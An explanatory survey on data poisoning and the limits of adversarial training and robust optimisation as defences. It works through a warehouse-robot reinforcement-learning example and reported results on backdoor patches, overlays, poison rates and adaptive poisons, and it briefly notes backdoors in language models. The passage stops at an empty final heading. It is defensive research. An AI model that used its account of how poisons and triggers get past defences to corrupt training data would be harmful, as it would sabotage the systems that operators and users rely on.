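# Limits of adversarial training and robust optimisation against sparse, delayed and hidden data poisoning

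## What are poisoning, adversarial training and robust optimisation?

In data poisoning, an attacker changes, adds or removes training data so that the machine-learning system trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Adversarial training and robust optimisation are two general methods of preparing a system for bad conditions. In adversarial training, developers train the system on the worst altered version of each example that they can find within a chosen set. In robust optimisation, they choose the solution whose worst result over a stated set of possibilities is best. Researchers devised both methods for other problems. Whether the methods also work against poisoning depends on how many records the attacker tampers with, when the harm appears, and how closely the poisoned records resemble ordinary ones.

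Poisoning attacks are older than today's AI systems. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists public cases such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it. Most of the work it reviews concerns image classifiers. Research on poisoning in reinforcement learning came later, and is further complicated because the data are records of decisions and their consequences.

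### How an agent learns from records

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to choose the actions that bring in the most reward over time. Its task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define this by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

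A hypothetical warehouse robot that carries pallets from shelves to loading bays illustrates this. Its state consists of its position, load, battery charge and what its sensors detect nearby. It can drive, turn, wait, lift, set down and recharge. It receives a reward of 10 for delivering a pallet to the right bay, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step. An older controller drove the robot for some weeks, and the operator logged 100,000 transitions in 500 runs of 200 steps. Each transition records the robot's state, the action it took, the reward it received and its next state. The operator wants to learn a better policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state, using only this log.

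The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards with later ones scaled down:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision a hundred steps ahead counts as about −37 instead of −100. A γ closer to 1 gives later rewards more weight but makes the problem harder to solve. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the computation most algorithms need grows with 1/(1 − γ).

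Many agents reach a policy through Q-values. The Q-value of a state and an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For the best policy, Q-values satisfy a recursive equation that Levine and colleagues set out:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the highest Q available in the next state)

An agent that knows these values needs no further planning, since it can take the action with the highest Q in each state. It learns them by working through its recorded transitions. Suppose that in one record the robot drives on at a junction, receives a reward of −1 and arrives beside bay 4. If the agent's highest current Q-value there is 9, the target is −1 + 0.99 × 9 = 7.91, and the agent moves its estimate for "junction, drive on" towards it. On later passes, the new estimate affects the targets for places one step before the junction,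 then for places before those. If somebody had changed the reward in that one record to 9, the target would have been 17.91, and the error would have spread to the same earlier places.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates the Q-values. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the network's training loss as the average squared difference between target and estimate across the stored records. This method assumes every record is accurate.

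Levine and colleagues distinguish three ways for an agent to get its training records. In the classic online arrangement, the agent acts, learns from the data it has just collected, and acts again. In the second, it adds its experience to a replay buffer, which holds transitions from all earlier versions of its policy, and draws on the whole buffer for each update. A record can therefore influence training long after the agent collected it. In the third, offline reinforcement learning, which is the robot's case, some other policy has collected a fixed dataset and the agent does not interact with the environment until its training is over. This suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where trial and error is dangerous, but the agent cannot go back to the junction and try again when a record looks odd.

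In offline learning, an agent tends to overestimate actions whose results it has never seen, so many methods keep the new policy close to the behaviour in the data. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* that if the data are corrupt, these methods keep the policy close to the corrupted data.

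### When, where and why attackers poison

Poisoning attacks a system during training. At deployment, an attacker can leave the system unchanged and disturb its inputs, for example by altering an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, which NIST calls evasion. The two are easy to confuse in reinforcement learning because "robust" is used for both. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) review a large body of defences and state that they deal with disturbances of agents that have already finished training. Yang and colleagues similarly observe that many offline methods learn from clean data and defend only at test time. A good robustness score in either literature is therefore, by default, evidence of resistance to disturbances after training rather than to poisoning.

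NIST also separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker directly alters the model's parameters. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes data poisoning as the more realistic scenario because the attacker needs to influence only the data stream, not the learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, an attacker can target any of the four parts of a transition. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists earlier work in which attackers manipulated rewards, actions or the dynamics that produce the next state. Yang and colleagues add the recorded state.

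Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by the attacker's aim. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to cause as many errors as possible on ordinary inputs. For the robot, this would mean fewer deliveries and more collisions throughout the warehouse. Targeted poisoning changes the system's behaviour only in particular cases, so the robot might work well except that it takes pallets for bay 7 to bay 9. A backdoor is behaviour that the system learns from poisoned data and shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A poisoned robot could drive normally for months, then stop whenever its camera detects a yellow sticker. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the system does what the attacker wants. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to influence both the training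 data and the inputs at test time. In this example, the attacker would have to poison the training data and also get a sticker placed where the robot's camera will see it.

These definitions come from classification, where each example stands alone. In a sequence of decisions, it also matters when the attacker intervenes. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. In trajectory-level poisoning, the attacker interferes while the data are being collected. (A trajectory is the sequence of transitions in one run.) For example, if somebody moves a floor marker in the warehouse and the robot turns into the wrong aisle, every later record of that run describes a journey that would not otherwise have happened, even though those records may be accurate. In transition-level poisoning, the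 attacker edits the log after the run is over. This changes only the edited records, because the robot has already completed its route.

Liu and colleagues measure interference during collection by the number of changed trajectories and later edits by the number of changed transitions, counting additions and deletions as changes in both cases. The unit affects how large an attack appears. One disturbed run in the robot's log is 0.2 per cent of the runs and may involve up to 200 records. Ten edited transitions in ten different runs are 0.01 per cent of the transitions but affect 2 per cent of the runs.

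### Adversarial training as a formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. They begin by specifying which disturbances the system must withstand. This is the perturbation set S. For images they let S contain every change that moves no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. For n training examples, with xᵢ as the i-th input and yᵢ as its correct label, training then means solving

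min over θ of Σᵢ ( max over δᵢ in S of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) )

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, δᵢ a disturbance of the i-th input, and L the loss, which is large when the network's answer is far from the label. Mądry and colleagues average over the whole data distribution, but the formula above sums over the available examples because those are all developers have in practice.

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network that searches, for each example, for the permitted disturbance that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the disturbed examples. The procedure alternates between the two. For the search, Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which starts somewhere within the permitted range, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moves back into the range if the step has left it, and repeats.

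The formula is attractive because if the loss is small for every disturbance in S, no attack within S can succeed. The search does not prove that the loss is small throughout S, since it may miss a worse disturbance. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual images and kept finding similar losses, which is good evidence, though not proof, that this type of search misses little. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept an accuracy of more than 89 per cent on handwritten digits and 46 per cent on a harder set of small colour photographs. The protection covers only disturbances in S, and a given attack may lie outside it.

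Schott and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for reinforcement learning. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost while an adversary picks the worst disturbance from a permitted set. The disturbance may change what the agent observes without changing the true state of the world, or it may change the dynamics, so that an action no longer has its usual effect.

### Robust optimisation as a formula

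Robust optimisation starts from a different worry. An operator who estimates transition probabilities from a limited log will get them somewhat wrong, and a policy that is excellent for the estimated probabilities may do badly under the true ones. The remedy is to plan for a whole set of environments at once. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the extension of Markov decision processes to such sets to work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005. In Grand-Clément's notation, with U for the set of environments, the problem is

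max over π of ( min over P in U of R(π, P) )

where π is a policy, P a full table of transition probabilities and R(π, P) the expected return of the policy in that environment. One can read it as a game. The planner chooses a policy, then an adversary, whom the literature sometimes calls Nature, chooses the environment from U that is worst for it. In the basic version Nature chooses once and the environment then stays fixed.

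A toy problem from Grand-Clément's notes illustrates the formula. An agent has two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1, the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, and the agent returns to the start from either. The set U contains two environments, which differ only in which action leads to the good state. A policy that uses only the current state does best in the worst case by choosing each action with equal probability every time. A policy with memory can choose at random once, observe the result and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, the guaranteed return is about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. These guarantees cover only the two environments in U.

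In applications, U is built from data. The natural procedure, as Grand-Clément describes it, is to average the observed transitions and include all probabilities within some distance of that average. The distance can depend on the number of observations. If the robot drove on at the junction 200 times and found the aisle beyond it blocked 4 times, the estimated probability of a blockage is 2 per cent. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the planner accounts for any probability up to 5 per cent.

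Both formulas take the training records as given. In adversarial training, the search for δᵢ starts from the recorded pair xᵢ and yᵢ. If an attacker has swapped the label, the procedure looks for the worst disturbance relative to the wrong label and trains the network to predict that label across the whole of S. In robust optimisation, the observed transitions fix the centre of U, and Grand-Clément's main model treats the rewards as known. An attacker who edits the log moves the centre, or changes the rewards, before anyone computes a worst case. A worst case over poisoned data would need a set whose members are whole datasets. Liu and colleagues define such a set, which contains every dataset that an attacker can reach from a clean one with at most r changes. They use it to derive certificates, which are proven bounds on how much a stated amount of poisoning can change the result.

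### Four properties of an attack

Four properties of poisoning attacks make trouble for a defender, and an attack can have any of them without the others.

An attack is sparse when it touches very few records or time steps. The usual measure is the poison rate, the share of training records the attacker changed or added. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes it as ε. Ten falsified transitions in the robot's log give a poison rate of 0.01 per cent.

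An attack is delayed when its harm appears well after the system takes in the poisoned data. For example, the attacker might falsify the log's records of a test drive through a cold-store aisle that the warehouse won't open until November. The robot trains on the log in June, works without fault all summer and fails in its first week in the cold store.

An attack is hidden when its records resemble benign ones under the checks the defender applies. For example, a false record might give a delivery to the wrong bay a reward of 10, the same as an honest delivery. A filter for unusual values would pass this record, but a clerk who compared the log with the scanner at the bay door would find it at once.

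An attack is weakly structured when it has no fixed trigger, size or timing that a defender could learn to recognise. For example, an attacker might lower a reward by 2 in one run, shift a recorded position by half a metre in another and delete a record in a third, at irregular intervals.

Experiments often cover only one of these properties. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) reports tests in which random noise, on a scale of one standard deviation, altered 30 per cent of the transitions. In the robot's log that would be 30,000 records, none with a trigger. Behaviour cloning, a method that imitates the recorded actions, lost only 0.4 per cent of its performance on average. A backdoor planted in twenty records with a yellow sticker is nearly the opposite case, because it is sparse, has a fixed trigger and does no harm until somebody shows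 the robot the sticker. The result is encouraging for plentiful random noise, but it does not show how well behaviour cloning would withstand those twenty records.

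## Does adversarial training stop poisoning of a type it was not trained on?

There is a sound argument for using adversarial training against poisoning if the attacker makes only small changes to the inputs and leaves the labels alone, even though the method takes the training records as given. Researchers tested the idea in experiments between 2021 and 2023, nearly all on image classifiers and mostly on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes.

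Poisoning studies usually give the size of a change to an image as a fraction of the brightness scale, which runs from 0 to 255. A poison of size 8/255 may move every pixel by up to 8 steps, which is hard for a person to see. The studies also report clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly when someone alters the images by up to a stated size.

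### Why it works on small changes

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) argued in *Better Safe Than Sorry* for adversarial training as a defence against what they call delusive attacks. The attacker slightly alters some or all of the training images, but keeps every label correct, so that the trained classifier does badly on ordinary images. Checking the labels will not expose the poison. If the attacker has altered every image, filtering does not help either, because nothing would remain to train on.

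Suppose the attacker has moved a training image x to x′, and the distance between them is at most ε. Distance is the same in both directions, so the original x lies within ε of x′. Adversarial training on x′ with a perturbation set of size ε pushes down the loss at the worst point within that range, and x is one of the points in the range. The loss at x therefore cannot exceed the worst loss around x′. Taken over the whole data distribution, this gives

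average loss on clean data ≤ average worst-case loss within ε of the poisoned data

The developer never has the clean data, but can lower the right-hand side by training, and the left-hand side can never be higher.

The inequality holds only if the attacker changes no labels and moves no image further than ε. The developer, who does not know ε, must also train with a perturbation limit at least that large. If the developer chooses a much larger limit, the inequality still holds, but the ceiling may be too high to be useful. Tao and colleagues also treat the training set as a distribution from which the developer draws in random order. They exclude data that the developer treats as a sequence, because an attacker could exploit the dependence between successive records.

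These conditions fit reinforcement learning poorly. Transitions from the same run depend on one another, and changing a reward from −1 to 9 in the warehouse robot's log is closer to changing a label than to disturbing an input. Training the robot on slightly shifted positions would not correct the false reward. The inequality would be relevant if an attacker shifted the recorded positions by a few centimetres, but someone would still have to extend the proof to sequences.

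Adversarial training works well where its assumptions hold. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with six different poisons of size 8/255. Ordinary training on the poisoned sets gave between 9.4 and 61.35 per cent accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.62 per cent after training on clean data. Adversarial training gave between 82.84 and 86.74 per cent with the poisoned sets and 85.18 per cent with the clean one. The poisons therefore reduced accuracy very little beyond the loss that adversarial training causes on clean data. Random noise within the same range hardly helped, so the benefit seems to come from searching for the worst disturbance.

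Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) reached the same result while developing an attack in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They added faint features of another class to each training image, so that a picture of a dog carried traces of a cat but kept the label "dog". A network trained on such pictures learns to associate cat features with the label "dog", so it classifies ordinary cats as dogs. One version of the poison reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 7.25 per cent, below random guessing. Adversarial training raised it to 83.01 per cent, whereas none of six other defences got above 25 per cent. Fowl and colleagues list the effectiveness of adversarial training as a limitation of their attack.

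The changes used in training do not always need to be as large as the poison's. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) describes existing poisons as fragile even when the developer trains on changes smaller than the attacker's. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues measured the overall length of a change instead of the largest change to any pixel. Their poisons had a length of 0.5. The best training length was about 0.4 for two of them and 0.25 for two others, and a length of about 0.1 was enough to remove much of the harm from a fifth. The inequality gives a sufficient condition, at least for average loss, but it is often stricter than necessary.

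The shape of the perturbation set can matter more than its size. Tao and colleagues used images that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR photograph. During training the digit alone predicts the label, so an ordinary network ignores the photograph. When the researchers randomised the digits, one such network's accuracy fell to 49.1 per cent, about chance. An earlier group used adversarial training that allowed changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range anywhere in the image, and got 51.6 per cent. Tao and colleagues allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph, and got 91.2 per cent. They could choose this set because they knew which part of the image was misleading, which a developer who suspects poisoning usually does not know.

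### Patches, overlays and warps

An attacker can plant a backdoor by pasting a conspicuous patch onto a few hundred images and leaving the rest unchanged, so the change to each image need not be small. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested how well adversarial training defends against such attacks, again with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

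The experiments used four backdoors. Two used patches, one a checkerboard of three by three pixels and the other a set of four small patches in the corners of the image. The other two changed the whole image. One blended in a picture of Hello Kitty, and the other, WaNet, warped the image smoothly. The poison rate was 0.5 per cent (250 images) for the patches and 5 per cent (2,500 images) for the whole-image triggers. The experiments tested several perturbation sets against each backdoor, and two mattered most. In pixel training, the search changes the brightness of each pixel by a limited amount. In spatial training, it moves pixels slightly to new positions.

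Pixel training failed against the checkerboard at the perturbation sizes that developers normally use. At 12/255, the attack success rate was still 100 per cent, and clean accuracy had dropped to about 80 per cent. Attack success fell to nearly zero only at 16/255, where clean accuracy was about 70 per cent. Spatial training did much better, reducing attack success to 3.03 per cent with a clean accuracy of 84.21 per cent. Ordinary training had an attack success rate of 100 per cent and a clean accuracy of 94.82 per cent.

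The Hello Kitty overlay gave the opposite result. Pixel training at only 4/255 cut attack success from 98.47 to 4.56 per cent, with 87.17 per cent clean accuracy, while spatial training left attack success at about 80 per cent. The warping attack, WaNet, was the easiest to stop, although it was then among the most advanced attacks. Every type of adversarial training tested weakened it.

Gao and colleagues suggest that moving pixels around easily distorts a small patch, so the network cannot learn to rely on it. A similar explanation probably holds for the overlay, which is faint at each pixel. Small changes in brightness can cancel much of it, but small movements leave it recognisable because it is large. A high-contrast patch stays plainly visible when each of its pixels changes by 12 steps out of 255. That does not explain why pixel training begins to work at 16 steps, where the patch is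 nearly as visible. Perhaps a network trained against such large disturbances no longer fits the rarer patterns in its data, which would also explain some of the lost accuracy.

Random disturbances would take much less computation than a search for the worst one, but they are a poor substitute. The checkerboard still succeeded 44.98 per cent of the time when random movements were strong enough to reduce clean accuracy to 83.68 per cent, about the same as under spatial training. The comparable success rate for the overlay against random noise was 56.86 per cent.

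According to Gao and colleagues, Weng, Lee and Wu claimed in 2020 that adversarial training on pixel changes strengthens a network's memory of the trigger and so makes it more vulnerable to backdoors. Gao and colleagues also found that attack success rose as they enlarged the perturbation set up to 12/255. They call the earlier claim incomplete because it overlooks larger sets, and they did not see the effect in spatial training.

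Pixel-based methods can also stop a backdoor completely in some conditions. In an experiment in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), with 5 per cent of the training set corrupted, a backdoor worked every time after ordinary training but never after adversarial training. Even at the highest corruption level tested, it worked only 5 per cent of the time after adversarial training. This may be because the adversarially trained network did not learn the poisoned examples. It got 2 per cent of its training examples wrong when none were corrupt and 7 per cent wrong when 5 per cent were, which is about the increase one would expect in that case.

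Adversarial training can weaken a backdoor, strengthen it or have no effect, depending on how the trigger relates to the set of perturbations the model is trained to resist. A developer would have to know the trigger to choose the right set.

### Combining two perturbation sets

Gao and colleagues tried to overcome this by training on small movements and pixel changes of up to 2/255 together. They tested this composite method on seven triggers from the same four families, and raised the poison rate for the patches to 1 per cent. Average attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.24 to 2.44 per cent, and no trigger succeeded more than 5.48 per cent of the time. Average clean accuracy also fell, from 94.41 to 81.60 per cent.

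The composite method compares well with the other defences tested. Anti-backdoor learning, which tries to identify poisoned examples early in training and then unlearn them, stopped one attack completely but let another succeed 98.83 per cent of the time. Neural attention distillation came closest, with an average attack success of 7.77 per cent and a better clean accuracy of 88.20 per cent. However, it repairs a network after training and needs a small set of data known to be clean, which the composite method does not need.

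On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the composite method was less consistent across attacks. The average attack success rate was 5.46 per cent, but an attack that blended a random pattern into images still succeeded 22.88 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell from 75.89 per cent without a defence to 56.18 per cent with the composite method.

The result may not generalise to other types of trigger. Gao and colleagues chose the two types of training after seeing which one worked on patches and which on whole-image triggers, and then tested the combination on those same triggers. This shows that one network can resist both at once. A trigger that neither brightness changes nor small movements disturb could still work, as patches did against a combination of pixel training and "perceptual" training, which limits how different an image may look according to a model of human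 vision.

Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence. The attacker altered 1 per cent of the training images so that an adversarially trained network would respond to the trigger. With pixel training at 8/255, the attack succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, whether the alterations were smaller or larger than 8/255. This evidence for the defence has two weaknesses. The test covered only pixel training, not the composite method, and the attack was weak, succeeding at most 48.68 per cent of the time even against a network with no defence. By comparison, the plain checkerboard, which requires no knowledge of the defence, had worked every time against pixel training at 12/255. A better attacker might succeed, since Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of the attacker's optimisation problem.

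### Poisons made for adversarial training

Other researchers kept to small changes and looked for poisons that would still work despite adversarial training. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) found a poison that lowers robust accuracy but leaves clean accuracy intact. This result is consistent with the same lead author's 2021 argument, because the inequality in that argument limits only the loss on undisturbed images.

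They explain the attack with a simple model, illustrated here with example numbers. Each example has the label +1 or −1. It has one strong feature, whose average is +1 or −1 to match the label, and many weak features, whose averages are only +0.01 or −0.01. A classifier that adds up enough weak features does well on undisturbed data. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.02 at test time can turn an average of +0.01 into −0.01, so that all the weak features point to the wrong label. Adversarial training on clean data with shifts of up to 0.02 exposes this weakness, and the resulting classifier gives the weak features no weight.

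Now a poisoner shifts every feature in the training data by 0.02 towards the correct label. For the label +1, this raises the average of the weak features from 0.01 to 0.03. The worst disturbance during training lowers it to 0.01, which is still on the right side, so the classifier keeps relying on the weak features. At test time the average is back to 0.01, and a shift of 0.02 reverses it as before. If there are at least 30,000 weak features and the noise is low, the classifier gets fewer than 1 per cent of the disturbed examples right. Tao and colleagues call the poison "hypocritical" because it makes the data look easier than they are.

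In this model, training against perturbations of size 0.03 would solve the problem, but training against smaller ones would not. For data in general, training against perturbations twice the size of the attacker's limit, ε, is provably always enough. A clean image lies within ε of its poisoned version, and a disturbed test image lies within ε of the clean one, so every disturbed test image lies within 2ε of the poisoned version.

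The experimental results are consistent with the theory. Tao and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training image by up to 8/255 and then trained adversarially with perturbations of up to the same size. Robust accuracy under a standard attack fell from 50.63 to 37.61 per cent, while clean accuracy rose from 82.17 to 88.07 per cent. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have concluded that the altered data were an improvement. Increasing the training perturbations to 14/255 raised robust accuracy to 52.92 per cent and lowered clean accuracy to 80 per cent.

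Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, did far more damage with a larger poison. Adversarial training discards faint, fragile features, so they built their poison from features that a robust network keeps. They also made the false association consistent by giving all images of one class features of the same other class. Clean accuracy after adversarial training fell from 85.14 to 56.52 per cent, and robust accuracy from 51.71 to 0.57 per cent. Robust accuracy on the poisoned training images was over 95 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent in normal training, so a developer watching this measure would have seen training go unusually well.

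However, the poison in this test had a size of 32/255, four times the 8/255 at which the developer trained. The result shows how badly adversarial training can fail when the poison is that much larger than the perturbation set. It does not contradict the 2021 inequality, which applies only when the training size is at least as large as the poison.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, studied the harder case in which the poison and the adversarial training use perturbations of equal size. Their poison introduces what they call entangled features, which blur the differences between classes. With both perturbations at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they report an accuracy drop of 13.31 per cent, which is seven times better than earlier attacks and equivalent to discarding 83 per cent of the training data.

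The inequality still holds in this case. The loss on clean images cannot exceed the worst-case loss around the poisoned ones, but a poison that makes the classes hard to tell apart can raise that worst-case loss. The bound is then too high to be of much use, so the inequality does not guarantee good accuracy.

The inequality also concerns average loss, while a targeted attacker may care about a single input. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, designed such attacks on adversarially trained networks. The attacker imperceptibly changes a small fraction of the training data and so controls the network's answer for one chosen image. One wrong answer among thousands hardly affects the average loss, so the average can be low even when the network is wrong about an image that matters, such as the camera view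 at the entrance to bay 7.

### How many images the attacker has to change

The poisons that reduce overall accuracy are not sparse. Tao and colleagues (2022), Wang and colleagues, and Fowl and colleagues all assume in their main experiments that the attacker changes the entire training set. Wen and colleagues list partial poisoning among the more challenging settings, so their headline figure presumably depends on the same assumption. The assumption is realistic if the attacker owns the data, as in the example Fowl and colleagues have in mind, where a social media company alters its users' photographs before publication so that nobody else can train on them. An outsider who adds records to someone else's dataset has much less control.

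When part of the data stays clean, most of the harm disappears. Wang and colleagues found that with 80 per cent of the images poisoned, clean accuracy recovered to 80.57 per cent and robust accuracy to 37.92 per cent, slightly better than training on the clean fifth alone. With 20 per cent poisoned, both accuracies were within half a point of their normal values. Results were similar for the hypocritical poison of Tao and colleagues (2022). Robust accuracy was 43.66 per cent with 80 per cent of the data poisoned, and with 20 per cent poisoned it was 50.56 per cent, practically the same as with clean data.

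Backdoors behave differently. The checkerboard backdoor needed only 250 of the 50,000 images, and it worked by making large changes to a few pixels in each. Adversarial training limits how far each record can mislead the network, but it has no setting for how many records an attacker may have changed. The 2021 argument works even if every record is poisoned, provided each change is small, but it gives no protection against even one record with a large change. This helps a sparse attacker, because making each change large is the obvious way to compensate for changing few records.

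The attacks of Zhang and colleagues succeed with few records and small changes, but the adaptive attack of Gao and colleagues, which used 1 per cent of the records, failed. These results do not show that small, sparse changes are harmless or that they usually succeed.

### The cost of a wider set

The natural response to all of these failures is to train on larger perturbations. To measure the drawbacks, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation sets of five sizes, once on clean data and once on data containing their 32/255 poison.

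| Largest pixel change in training | Clean accuracy after training on clean data (%) | Clean accuracy after training on poisoned data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62 | 18.05 |
| 4/255 | 90.17 | 22.16 |
| 8/255 | 85.14 | 56.52 |
| 16/255 | 67.94 | 67.36 |
| 32/255 | 34.50 | 32.53 |

With training at 16/255, the poison has little effect on clean accuracy, even though the perturbation set is only half as large as the poison. But accuracy is 17 points lower than with training at 8/255 on clean data. With training at 32/255, where the set covers the whole poison, accuracy is 32.53 per cent. That is lower than the 56.52 per cent left when the attack succeeds against training at 8/255.

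Adversarial training lowers accuracy more on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, Fowl and colleagues cite a fall in accuracy from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent for adversarial training on clean data. Adversarial training also takes more computation, because the search for the worst disturbance runs again at every update. The seven-step search used in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* adds seven passes through the network to each update.

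Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. This loss is clearly worth accepting against an attacker who alters the entire dataset, since accuracy may otherwise fall below chance. The decision is harder for a backdoor in 250 images, because the backdoor doesn't affect ordinary inputs. Adversarial training would make the model less accurate on those inputs, and would protect inputs that contain a trigger only if the developer chose a suitable set of perturbations to train against.

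In reinforcement learning, training against a wide set of perturbations can also erase distinctions that the task depends on. Suppose bays 7 and 9 are six metres apart, and the operator trains the robot to choose the same action whenever its recorded position is wrong by up to three metres. If the recorded position is halfway between the bays, the robot can't tell which one it is approaching. A narrower set would avoid this problem but would not cover a yellow sticker or a false reward. An attacker can also use a state that occurs in normal operation as the trigger, and then the width of the set doesn't matter. Adversarial training may similarly miss a backdoor already in a language model, because developers can train only on the inputs their search produces, which may not include the trigger.

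*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training so that the simulated attacker poisons the training data instead of disturbing the test inputs.

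## Does it help to train against the poisoner itself?

Training against simulated poisoning exposes a system to the kind of data an attacker would produce. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers and on agents that learn from rewards. Two related defences calculate what an attacker would do to the data, without running a simulated attack. All of these methods work well when the real attacker resembles the assumed one. Against other attackers, some still protect well, but others do worse than no defence.

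### Making poisons in every batch

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues mainly consider targeted poisoning of image classifiers. In this attack, the attacker slightly alters some training images, without changing their labels, so that the network mislabels one other image, the target.

The defender doesn't know which image is the target, so the defence uses ordinary training images as stand-ins. Networks train on small batches of images, and the defence does the following with each batch:

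1. It splits the batch at random into "poisons" and "targets". In the main experiments, about three quarters of the images became poisons.
2. It picks a wrong label for the targets, namely the label that is most common among the poisons.
3. It alters the poisons slightly, so that training on them would push the network towards the wrong label for the targets.
4. It puts the two groups back together with their correct labels and updates the network on all of them.

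The network therefore learns to label the targets correctly despite the poison. The third step can use any existing poisoning attack. Geiping and colleagues mostly used gradient matching, which alters the poisons until training on them would change the network's parameters in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target. The defender can work with the actual network and uses only five rounds of adjustment, whereas an attacker normally needs about 250 and has to guess what the victim's network will look like.

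The table shows how networks trained against gradient matching performed under various attacks. Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs make the poisons resemble the target in the network's internal representation. MetaPoison simulates several steps of the victim's training, and the hidden-trigger attack plants a backdoor that responds to a patch. Where possible, the attackers knew about the defence and prepared their poisons on a network trained with it.

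| Attack | What the victim trains | Success without defence (%) | Success with defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90.00 | 0.00 |
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.50 | 10.00 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, already pretrained | 80.00 | 8.33 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100.00 | 0.00 |
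| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.59 | 3.32 |

The defence worked on attacks it had not been trained on. Against the hidden-trigger backdoor, it did better than training on that attack, which still left the attack with a success rate of 24.78 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because each comes from only 20 trials. An attack that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent.

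In a test with Bullseye Polytope, the attacker changed 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255. Training against the same attack cut its success from 100 to 10 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy, from 91.97 to 88.64 per cent. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 cut success to 5 per cent, but accuracy fell to 77.80 per cent. Both methods raised training time from eight minutes to about 40. The share of poisons in each batch mattered a great deal, since the attack still succeeded 70 per cent of the time when only half of the images in a batch were poisons.

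Two filters that detect unusual groups of images did better in this test. They stopped the attack completely, kept accuracy above 91 per cent and took almost no extra time. However, Geiping and colleagues had given the filters the exact number of poisons, and this attack is easier to filter because it gathers many poisons around the target. Against gradient matching on a network trained from scratch, training on poisons protected the network much better than filters did.

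Patches were harder to defend against. The attacker pasted a trigger of four by four pixels, either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo, onto 5 per cent of the training images. Training with patches of random noise cut the attack's success rate from 69.89 to 29.77 per cent for the checkerboard, but only from 79.68 to 66.06 per cent for the logo. Training with patches cut from other photographs brought both rates down to about 26 per cent and hardly reduced accuracy or added time. Searching for the worst possible patch took six hours and barely helped against either trigger. Geiping and colleagues think the worst patch is difficult to find, so the search may have failed to find it.

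### Practising on falsified rewards

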